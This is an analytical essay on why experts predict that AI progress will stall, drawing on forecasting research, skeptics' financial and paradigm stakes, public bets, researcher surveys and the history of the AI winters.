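Denrell and Fang tested whether forecasters who correctly predict extreme outcomes are also accurate overall, using two laboratory experiments and *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey of about 50 economists. They used survey forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average forecast (Keohane, 2011, *That guy who called the big one?*). The economists who did best on extreme outcomes did worse overall. The analyst who correctly predicted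 the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, missed by 41.5 percent on average across all forecasts, compared with 17.4 percent for the others (Denrell, 2013, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). The survey's top forecaster for 2005, Sung Won Sohn, had predicted high inflation after a jeans maker told him it couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods.

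If AI did stall next year, the stall would bring fame to the commentators who had predicted it, but no one could learn much about their judgment from that success without also counting their earlier misses. The same is true of an optimist who correctly predicted one sudden jump in capabilities.

The study doesn't show that the bold economists were chasing attention. Denrell says he and Fang chose the survey partly because its forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. Yet Ottaviani and Sørensen name the same survey as an example of a contest that rewards exaggeration. In NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang's research on the prediction of extreme events is mentioned*, Fang says bold forecasters overestimate how likely extreme events are, which would mean they believe what they predict.

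*Forecaster Misbehavior*, by Broer and Kohlhas, compared strategic exaggeration with overconfidence. It found that individual forecasters of American growth and inflation overreact to public information as well as to their own. Overreaction to public information fits poorly with the simple contest model, in which forecasters stand out by giving extra weight to what only they know.

### Tetlock's study of experts

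The best-known evidence on fame and accuracy comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years, in rounds that began in 1988 and 1992. The Journal of Accountancy reports a total of 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on such matters. According to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, experts usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock scored them on calibration, meaning whether things they gave a 10 percent chance happened about 10 percent of the time, and on discrimination, meaning whether they gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what didn't.

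Tetlock's experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome an equal chance, and they did worse than simple rules that projected the recent past forward. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had asked hard questions and left out absurd answers, which raised the score of random guessing. The comparison with the simple rules is harder to dismiss. Such a rule would have correctly predicted continued AI progress every year since 2018, but it could never have predicted a turning point. On Freakonomics, Tetlock gave the example of Egypt, where anyone who kept predicting that Hosni Mubarak would stay in power was right for years until he fell.

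Tetlock found that thinking style mattered more than experience. "Hedgehogs" explain everything with one big idea, while "foxes" combine many smaller ones and doubt grand theories. Foxes did better on both scores, partly because they changed their minds more. When an outcome surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs about 59 percent as much as the rules of probability required, compared with only 19 percent for hedgehogs.

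These figures suggest that forecasters can honestly stay confident for too long. The forecaster in the earlier example, who began 70 percent sure of a theory that implied an imminent stall, should have dropped to 54 percent after a year without one. A typical fox would have dropped to about 60 percent and a typical hedgehog to about 67 percent. A hedgehog could be equally slow to give up the idea that scaling alone leads to human-level AI.

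Keohane also reports Tetlock's finding that the more in demand experts were, the bolder and less accurate their predictions were, but he doesn't say how large the difference was. The experts took part anonymously, so their forecasts in the study could not win them an audience. The media may have sought out the famous ones because they sincerely held bold views. The famous experts may also have grown used to sounding certain in public and kept doing so in private. Rewards matter in both cases, but in the first they affect which experts the public hears without changing what anyone believes.

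### Newsletters, jobs and access

Some skeptics gain obvious rewards from their forecasts. Zitron sells a newsletter for $70 a year or $7 a month, with subscriber-only articles that include several "Hater's Guides" to AI and finance. He tells readers that their subscriptions let him write long free pieces like *AI Is Slowing Down*. He also hosts a podcast and discussed the AI bubble on Bloomberg the week before that piece appeared. Marcus also writes a newsletter and has written books such as *Rebooting AI* and *Taming Silicon Valley*. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists his 2026 column "9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)".

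Subscription income differs from the payoffs in the worked example because it arrives before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a stall forecast earned an extra unit of reputation on publication. It would then be worth 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the penalty for being wrong would have to rise from 1.5 to 2.75 to cancel its advantage over the consensus.

Zitron's critics have complained that he has no money in the market and therefore no "skin in the game". He replied that they could not imagine someone whose position came from morals or beliefs rather than greed or tribalism. Without investments, he cannot be talking AI shares down to profit when they fall, but he also loses no money if they rise. His newsletter still gives him a stake, because people who subscribe for attacks on the AI industry might leave if he concluded that the industry was healthy.

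However, this doesn't show that he doubts what he writes. An honest skeptic who argued as well would attract the same readers and charge the same price. If 25 commentators sincerely expect a stall, subscriptions and television invitations may determine which of them can afford to write about it full time. The public would then hear from a few well-paid skeptics even if none of them had changed a forecast for money.

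Optimists have at least as much to gain, though their rewards are harder to trace to a forecast. AI researchers have higher salaries and more valuable shares if investors expect rapid progress. By Zitron's count, Anthropic raised $95 billion in a few rounds starting in February 2026. Writers and analysts who depend on AI companies for interviews or early access to models have a reason not to call the companies' work a dead end. Dramatic forecasts of superintelligence also find a large audience. Companies also use forecasts for other purposes, such as influencing regulation.

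Laster and colleagues describe a 1990 study in which the economist Takatoshi Ito found that exchange-rate forecasters leaned toward outcomes that would benefit their employers. He called this "wishful expectations" but couldn't tell whether they did it deliberately. An optimist at an AI company or a skeptic who sells a newsletter could also believe a forecast that is skewed toward their own interests.

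People who change jobs provide a partial test of whether employers shape forecasts. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years and was still strongly optimistic about AI progress that December. His views evidently did not depend on an OpenAI salary, although former employees may keep shares, and his reputation already rested on those views. He then agreed to a penalty if he turned out to be wrong, which few forecasters on either side do.

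### Bets as a cost for being wrong

In 2022 Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against Elon Musk's claims about the future of AI. An offer alone costs nothing, but Marcus and Brundage agreed to a bet and published its terms on December 30, 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

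The tasks range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and three require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. A panel that both men accept will judge whether AI could do each task with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it.

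At these odds, Brundage needs to be more than 91 percent sure of winning for the bet to favor him (10/11 ≈ 0.91), while Marcus needs only a 9 percent chance. The terms include a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In a January 2025 copy of the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. The bet remains open, and the judges may take months to decide after the deadline.

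The bet between Marcus and Brundage is a weak test of stall forecasts. Brundage wins only if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks, including at least one of the three prize-caliber ones. Marcus could therefore win even after three years of rapid progress in which AI mastered the other seven. Losing also carries little financial penalty, because both men have pledged to donate their stakes regardless, and the result decides only who picks the charity. Marcus's $2,000 stake is about what 29 annual subscribers pay Zitron. The main risk for both men is losing publicly on terms they wrote themselves.

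*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and a different Marcus, describes a bet closer to Zitron's claims about money. Marcus agreed to pay $25,000 if the AI market crashed. He put the chance at about 4 percent and Remmelt at about 25 percent. Given these estimates, both would expect to gain if Remmelt staked anything from about $1,050 to $8,300 in return. A crash requires two of three conditions. One is that Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $400 million, and another is that Nvidia's data-center revenue drops below $8.5 billion in any quarter through the end of 2026. AI companies could disappoint investors badly without meeting either condition.

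A dated forecast puts its author's reputation at risk, even with no money involved. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that the prediction will probably turn out wrong. The post also asks for more precise wording and for predictions about earlier milestones, which would have let outsiders check Anthropic's progress before the deadline.

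## Researchers' stakes in rival approaches to AI

Many of the best-known skeptics are researchers who favor a different way of building AI. Someone who has spent decades on one approach has students, grants, a reputation and sometimes a company that depend on it, and may find it hard to admit that a rival approach is doing better. Paradigm loyalty is attachment to an approach because of such ties, beyond what the evidence supports. If it explains the repeated predictions of a stall, researchers would mostly predict stalls in approaches other than their own, and poor results from their own approach would do little to change their minds.

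Researchers' loyalty to an approach is hard to tell from their expertise, because the same years of work produce both. A linguist who thinks that language models lack something may be defending a career, or may have noticed something an engineer would miss. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, recommend skepticism toward people assessing a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. They also cite sociological research which predicts that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed. If so, certainty in a specialist is more suspicious than doubt, which is normal.

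Researchers' expectations vary with the research community they belong to. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose several. Among people recruited through conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task, 46 percent chose whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain in software. Nobody in a group drawn from the 100 most-cited AI researchers chose it. Across all groups, 48 percent chose cognitive science and 40 percent chose artificial neural networks, which were then beginning to overtake the alternatives.

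Loyalty to an approach can also affect how researchers read an unwelcome result. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, only 37 percent thought that reasoning requires a guarantee of correct results. The three researchers in charge of the chapter on reasoning, who have all worked on formal methods that give such guarantees, suggested that the field might need to explain the importance and success of those methods better. They may be right, since engineers use formal methods to verify computer chips, but a researcher who works on neural networks would probably have drawn a different lesson.

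### The missing-ingredient argument

Researchers who favor another approach tend to argue for a stall in four steps:

1. Intelligence needs a certain ingredient, such as symbols, causal models, world models or learning from experience.
2. Current systems lack it.
3. More scaling cannot supply it.
4. Therefore progress will stop.

An early version helped to sink the perceptron, a simple neural network from the late 1950s. As Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, recounts, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a perceptron with one layer cannot compute certain basic functions. One is "exclusive or", which should give yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. The perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold t. To compute the function, its weights would have to satisfy

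w₁ > t, w₂ > t, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t and 0 ≤ t

The first two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t. This contradicts the third condition, so no amount of training data can produce weights that meet all the conditions.

The first three steps of the argument were therefore correct for this machine, but the conclusion was wrong about neural networks. A network with an extra layer can solve the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output unit turns on only if the first is on and the second is off. In the 1980s, researchers in the supposedly exhausted field of neural networks learned to train such layers effectively. In the meantime, Chauvet writes, researchers who favored symbols had almost undisputed control of research funding, graduate programs and journals.

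The supposed ingredient may also be unnecessary. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a machine would need to use cues on the fringes of consciousness to match people at recognizing patterns. Neural networks now recognize faces and speech very well, and nobody has had to show that they are conscious. Dreyfus made this mistake without belonging to either the symbolic or the neural-network camp, both of which he attacked.

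The ingredient may also emerge from training. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. This result means that step 3 needs evidence of its own, but it doesn't prove that scaling will produce every kind of world model, because a game board is much simpler than the physical world.

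People also disagree about when a technique counts as new. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) uses "current methods" to mean known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas". If a skeptic considered training language models to reason at length a new idea and a developer considered it an extension of current methods, both could claim that OpenAI's o1 proved them right.

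Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth doesn't follow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes whether scaling will keep improving AI from whether those improvements will add up to general intelligence. A system without causal reasoning might get better at programming for another ten years. The paper also describes a stronger version of the argument, that current systems cannot invent the designs that would replace them. Even then, human researchers could still find those designs.

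### Marcus, LeCun, Sutton and Chollet

Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbols, meaning explicit variables and rules. A program with a rule for addition can add any two numbers, while a network trained only on examples may fail on unfamiliar numbers. He made this case in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, long before the scaling boom, and much of his reputation depends on it. Marcus also founded a machine-learning company, which Uber bought, and in 2025 he urged investors and governments to back companies trying alternatives to scaling. He granted that scaling might be part of the solution. He now counts language models that write and run code as a step toward his own approach.

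Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks AI needs a world model, an internal simulation of what will happen next and what an action would change. His designs learn from video and other sensory data and predict an abstract description of the next moment, leaving out unpredictable detail. They are still neural networks, so their success would also be a success for deep learning.

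In 2022 LeCun published a plan for such systems and ridiculed Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which went on to spend heavily on language models despite his doubts about them. He has since left and started a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build world models. He already held his opinion in 2022, so the company cannot have caused it, but it does give him a financial reason to keep it. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. According to Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with LeCun, told The Guardian that AI could hit a wall but that this was unlikely.

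Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Supporters of scaling often cite the essay, but Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of its lesson, because they learn by imitating what people have written. In 2025 he argued that agents that learn continually from their own experience would surpass language models.

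Sutton has a large stake in this forecast. He won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, and he has worked with Keen Technologies, a startup that pursues general intelligence. Yet he predicts more progress. AI companies already use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, so they have adopted part of what he calls for without switching to a different field. His remaining objection is that these models mostly stop learning once training ends.

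François Chollet, a former Google engineer, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. He favors program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that produces the right outputs, with a neural network guiding the search. He co-founded a company, Ndea, to pursue this approach, and he also co-founded the organization that runs the ARC competition. If language models solved his puzzles easily, his theory and his benchmark would lose some of their appeal.

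In June 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress toward general intelligence by several years. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on a version of ARC where GPT-4o had scored about 5 percent. Chollet, who helped announce the result, changed his view of what such systems could do. He called the result a surprising and important advance and said that people needed to revise their intuitions about AI. But he kept his theory of what made such abilities possible, suggesting that o3 worked by searching through programs written in ordinary language, which would make it similar to his own method. OpenAI had not published enough detail for outsiders to check this.

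All four favor the approach they know best, as paradigm loyalty would predict. But LeCun, Sutton and Chollet expect AI to advance by other routes, and only Marcus is known for saying that the field is hitting a wall. Loyalty explains their choice of approach better than it explains forecasts of a general stall.

### Researchers committed to scaling

Supporters of scaling have careers to protect too. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws related a model's loss, or prediction error, to the computing power C used to train it:

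loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that each tenfold increase in computing power cut a model's loss by about 11 percent. Several of the paper's authors, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, later founded Anthropic. Their reputations and their company benefited from the belief that such trends would continue. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, so anyone who infers general intelligence from the trend has to add an assumption, just as skeptics do when they infer a stall from a missing ingredient.

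Some supporters of scaling were as certain as the skeptics. In May 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single model that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. That month Nando de Freitas, one of the Gato researchers, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!", declaring victory for an approach he had just used in his own work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of AI agents, quotes the Gato researchers' claim that scaling up data, computing power and parameters could produce a broadly capable agent. *Position* itself says that returns from scaling are diminishing and recommends agents as the way past the bottleneck, so its skepticism about scaling also favors its authors' approach.

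Some supporters of scaling have also changed their minds. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the people most responsible for its bet on scale, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. By then he ran a startup that had far less computing power than OpenAI and would benefit if ideas mattered more. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2024 that scaling laws were only empirical observations and that some skepticism about them was healthy. He had less to gain from saying so, because Microsoft was spending billions of dollars on the assumption that the laws would hold.

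### Surveys of researchers

Many researchers beyond these few also doubt scaling. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76 percent of respondents to the AAAI survey said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Journalists sometimes narrowed the claim. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models, and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes a survey question about whether neural networks alone would be enough.

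The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 percent worked mainly at universities and 19 percent in corporate research. They could skip topics, and only about 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning. If the same share answered the AGI question, the 76 percent would be about 200 people. Respondents also tended to answer questions about their own specialties. Only 31 percent answered the questions on embodied AI, the study of AI systems with physical bodies. About three-quarters of that group called the topic relevant to their own research, and a similar share agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI. AAAI warned about self-selection in these answers.

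Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked natural language processing (NLP) researchers for their own views and what they expected their colleagues to think. Of the 480 people who completed the survey in May and June 2022, the analysis used the 327 who had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5 percent of those eligible. Americans and Twitter users were probably overrepresented. Only 17 percent agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. Respondents had predicted on average that 47 percent would agree, the largest such error in the survey.

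Skeptics of scaling may therefore feel outnumbered even when most of their colleagues privately agree with them, which could lead an honest skeptic to argue more forcefully than necessary. Paradigm loyalty is also a less satisfying explanation for the skepticism, because the doubt wasn't confined to a few people with rival companies. Still, 73 percent of the respondents worked in academia, where few people could afford to train the largest models, so many had some reason to hope that progress didn't depend on scale alone.

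Neither survey found that most researchers expected a stall. In the 2022 survey, 57 percent agreed that recent large models were significant steps toward AGI. If 83 percent rejected the strong claim about scaling, at least about 40 percent held both views (57 + 83 − 100 = 40, which is approximate because some people skipped questions). These respondents thought the field was making important progress with methods that would not be enough by themselves.

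The survey question closest to a stall forecast was about an "NLP winter", a fall of at least half in funding and jobs for language research. Thirty percent of respondents expected one within ten years, though only 7 percent agreed without reservation, and 62 percent expected one within thirty years. These respondents did not necessarily expect technical progress to stall. Michael and colleagues point out that they might have expected a few rich companies to monopolize the work, or language research to merge with the rest of AI.

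Expert bodies can misjudge a method too. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) said the recent dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end". Five years later, the next AI100 panel credited scaling with the main advances of the period.

### What happens when eminent scientists die

The physicist Max Planck wrote that new scientific truths triumph because their opponents eventually die. In AI, this would mean that skeptics trained in older approaches keep predicting a stall until a new generation replaces them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) report that earlier studies of other sciences found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do. They tested the related idea that eminent scientists discourage newcomers from entering their fields.

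Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 small research areas where these scientists had worked to similar areas whose leading scientists had survived. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by about 21 percent relative to the comparison areas, while papers by everyone else rose by about 9 percent. The additional papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

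Outsiders apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. The eminent scientists didn't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders entered a field less often when the leader's surviving collaborators were a close-knit group or could limit access to funding and publication.

The study supports the idea that prominent people can shape which approaches a field explores. It did not measure what the scientists believed or predicted, so it cannot show that loyalty makes anyone forecast a stall. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fields organized differently, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams. Frontier AI is organized more like particle physics than like a typical medical laboratory. Today, the leaders a newcomer to AI would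 hesitate to challenge also include the people who built their careers on scaling.

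## How researchers remember the AI winters

Researchers with no stake in a rival approach may still predict a stall because they know that AI has collapsed before. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives the standard account. In the 1950s and 1960s, the field's founders promised machines that would match people within a generation. Minsky and Papert then showed how little the simplest neural networks could do, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very negative report on AI for British research funders. Funding fell sharply in Britain and the United States. It returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that follow rules collected from human specialists, and for large government projects in Japan and the United States. Expert systems failed in situations their rules didn't cover, and by the late 1980s a second winter had begun. When Mitchell finished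 her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the term "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

Anyone who was 20 in 1973 is now over 70, so most AI researchers know about the first winter only from older colleagues, histories and articles. Many of those accounts were written as warnings.

### From a warning to a prediction

The term "AI winter" is older than the second winter. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a 1984 conference panel that the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott opened by describing a worst case. In his scenario, within five years the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative would fail to produce self-driving vehicles, Japan's government would abandon computing, every startup would go under, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid any mention of AI. McDermott thought neither this nor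 a milder version was very likely. He wanted his colleagues to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

The panelists disagreed about the danger. Roger Schank of Yale worried that big companies were filling new AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When the groups disappointed, he expected company presidents to complain to senior defense officials, who would cut research funding. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed the best-known expert system for the computer maker DEC, thought disappointed customers would simply become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the military agency that paid for much AI research, expected many failures but thought government support would continue.

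The worst-case scenario turned out to be fairly accurate. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that DARPA gave up on its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists had to hire new specialists to maintain the systems. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. Well-informed people had underestimated the risk of a winter, which lends some support to those who warn of one today.

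Later writers kept using the story to urge restraint. Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, which Muehlhauser quotes, describes older researchers in the early 1980s cautioning younger ones against claiming too much. In *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) recalls that fear of a winter persisted in the mid-1990s, when the field's American association was trying to predict realistically what AI could contribute. In *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, Hendler (2008) asked whether another winter was coming and answered, "Not if we take action now."

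In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) reports that Hendler blamed the 1980s winter on three things. Government cuts in the 1970s took five to ten years to have their full effect, because projects with approved funding continued. Researchers "disowned" expert systems that worked in industry and turned to problems where they had made less progress. Hardware also became much cheaper, which upset the balance of power among research groups. Drawing on this account, Wilson advises language researchers to set realistic expectations when they speak with journalists and to claim credit for older successes, such as spam detection and early search engines. Wilson says it is hard to tell whether Hendler's conditions exist now, and doesn't forecast a winter.

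Such a warning makes sense even for someone who thinks a winter is unlikely. Suppose a winter would cost the field 100 units of funding and has a 10 percent chance of happening. If restraint costs 3 units and halves that chance, it saves 5 units on average. A researcher could therefore warn of a winter every year without expecting one, and counting those warnings as predictions of stagnation would overstate how often skeptics had been wrong.

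Warnings also protect researchers' credibility with funders. A researcher can win a grant with a bold promise, but the whole field suffers if the promise fails. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he feared another disappointment. Schank admitted on the 1984 panel that he had not delivered what he promised, and that a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. His warning also suited his wish for more people to do basic science and fewer to build expert systems.

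Some writers have gone further and used the story to make a forecast. Mitchell quotes McDermott's scenario but leaves out his doubt that it would happen, and she replaces the name of the Strategic Computing Initiative with "[funding]", so her readers see what looks like a general prophecy that came true about five years later. She uses it to argue that people repeatedly become overconfident because they misunderstand intelligence, for example by treating success at one narrow task as a first step toward general intelligence. In mid-2021 she concluded that the cycle of springs and winters was "likely to continue". Her forecast had no date, so the release of GPT-4 less than two years later doesn't disprove it.

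Other details also changed in retelling. In October 2014, Wikipedia's article *AI winter* credited the 1984 warning to Schank and Marvin Minsky, although Minsky was not among the speakers McDermott introduced. The article described a winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. McDermott had instead worried about too much optimism. If Wikipedia's account were right, researchers who kept warning of a winter might help cause one.

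### Does a boom imply a winter?

The argument from this history is that AI's past booms ended in winters, so the present one will too. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* reported in 2018 that some scientists were convinced another winter was coming, though it said recent advances might have broken the pattern. By March 2020 the idea was common enough for seven experts to discuss it in AIhub's *Can we avoid another “AI winter”?* Vanian's 2021 article was headlined *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter*.

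Two cases are very few. One simple way to reason from them is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate of winters as equally likely. If k of n past booms ended in winter, the chance that the next one will is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If all rates are considered equally likely beforehand, two winters after two booms give an estimated 75 percent chance that the next boom will also end in a winter. The 90 percent range for the underlying rate is about 37 to 98 percent, so winters could follow nearly every boom or only a little over a third of them.

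The share of booms that failed also depends on which booms are counted. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas in the same period, and both reached the market through startups with close ties to universities. The database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. Someone who counted only these two booms would find that half of them failed.

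The pattern also can't give a useful date for the next winter. Muehlhauser dates the first period of hype from 1956 to 1973, or 17 years. The expert-systems boom lasted about seven years, from 1980 to 1987. If the deep-learning boom began around 2010, a winter would have been due in 2027 based on the length of the first boom, or in 2017 based on the second.

Funding has changed as well. Haigh's earlier column in Communications of the ACM, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, gives three reasons why early AI was so vulnerable to government decisions. A few laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had little to sell. Only the third has clearly changed, since AI companies now have paying customers. Frontier research is still concentrated and extremely expensive. Private money isn't necessarily safer than government money, since private investors also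 backed the expert-systems startups.

Technical progress can continue even during a real winter. DARPA's speech-recognition research went well while its other projects disappointed, and later work built on the vehicle research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, in the middle of what Haigh calls a two-decade slump. Many researchers carried on under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", much as McDermott had imagined. A skeptic could reply that capabilities now depend far more on spending, so a funding collapse would do more damage than in 1990. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on the present cost of training models, and the history of past winters adds no support to it.

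### The disputed first winter

Haigh accepts the second winter but denies that the first happened. He looked for signs that the AI community shrank in the 1970s and found signs of growth instead. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading professional society in computing, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. Membership then grew about 23 percent a year, reaching 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members, by mid-1978, supposedly near the end of the winter's worst years. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books.

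He also questions the usual explanation for the cuts, because AI lost funding partly for reasons unrelated to its promises. British funders commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. In the United States, politicians worried during the Vietnam War about the military's power over universities, so Congress barred the agency that became DARPA from paying for research without a direct military use.

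Haigh suggests that any cuts hit the elite laboratories hardest, and that their researchers and graduates were the people most likely to give keynote speeches, write memoirs and shape the field's memory. This would explain why AI researchers remember a bad decade for a few famous groups as a winter for the whole field.

His society membership figures measure interest in AI rather than funding for it, and he calls them only a first step. The standard story does fit some early cases well. After an expert committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was doing badly, American funding for it dried up. Historians also disagree about when the winters happened. According to Muehlhauser, Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", while other histories have a winter beginning around 1973.

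In 2016, Muehlhauser examined the claim that repeated past hype should make people discount today's forecasts. He concluded that predictions of human-level AI came mostly in the first period of hype. Excitement in the 1980s was mainly about useful products for narrow tasks, and the collection of forecasts he studied contained only three published predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in that collection.

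If Haigh and Muehlhauser are both right, no general winter followed the first boom, despite its extravagant predictions about general intelligence, and a winter followed the second even though it had few such predictions. Neither is a close precedent for a boom with both predictions of human-level AI and large commercial sales. The winter after the second boom is still a good reason to doubt that customers will keep paying for products that cost too much to maintain.

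### How the memory affects forecasts

Muehlhauser's histories left him with the impression that the failure of the early predictions made experts more cautious. After about 1973, few of them discussed human-level AI as something they might see within a few decades. If they had already corrected for past hype, a reader who discounted their forecasts again for the same reason would overcorrect. But the memory of failed predictions may not have been what made them cautious. Researchers had also learned that many of their central problems became harder so quickly with size that no known method could solve the large ones exactly in a practical time, which would have made even someone with no failed predictions more cautious.

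McDermott noticed in 1984 that the unease was greatest among people who had worked in AI for more than about four years, and so had joined before the boom. *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"*, a 2019 blog post, collected remarks from his panel because they seemed to describe how many AI researchers felt 35 years later. These are personal impressions, and neither Haigh nor Muehlhauser measured how memories of a winter affect forecasts.

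The memory of failure can also keep people from noticing when a method starts to work. Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, one of the most widely used, because earlier attempts had failed. Researchers revived them within a few years. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that the familiar story, in which Minsky and Papert's book proved neural networks hopeless, took shape later, as symbolic AI became dominant. DARPA was cautious about the revival, treating neural networks as promising but unproven in its 1988 study. According to a summary accompanying Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh argues in a later column that the winter helped new ideas because researchers lost faith in the approaches that had dominated.

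Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, was a doctoral student at Edinburgh when Lighthill's report came out. He worked on neural networks through both winters, yet in 2023 he told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Seeing most of his field write off an approach that later succeeded may have taught him to distrust predictions of failure. Mitchell, who started her career during the second winter, came to expect another.

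To measure the effect, someone could ask researchers who entered AI before 1987 and those who entered later the same questions, with specific dates, and control for age and preferred approach. But the earlier group would consist mostly of people who stayed in the field, like Hinton. People the winter convinced that AI had no future probably left, so the survey would miss them.

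## Broken promises by AI optimists

People who know nothing about the AI winters can still conclude that AI has stalled, because AI's supporters keep promising things that don't arrive on time. Once someone promises a capability by a certain date, the public judges AI against that promise, and ordinary progress looks like failure. The person who made the promise becomes less believable, even when they later report a real advance. A skeptic who called the promise absurd becomes more believable, including when they make the separate prediction that AI will stall.

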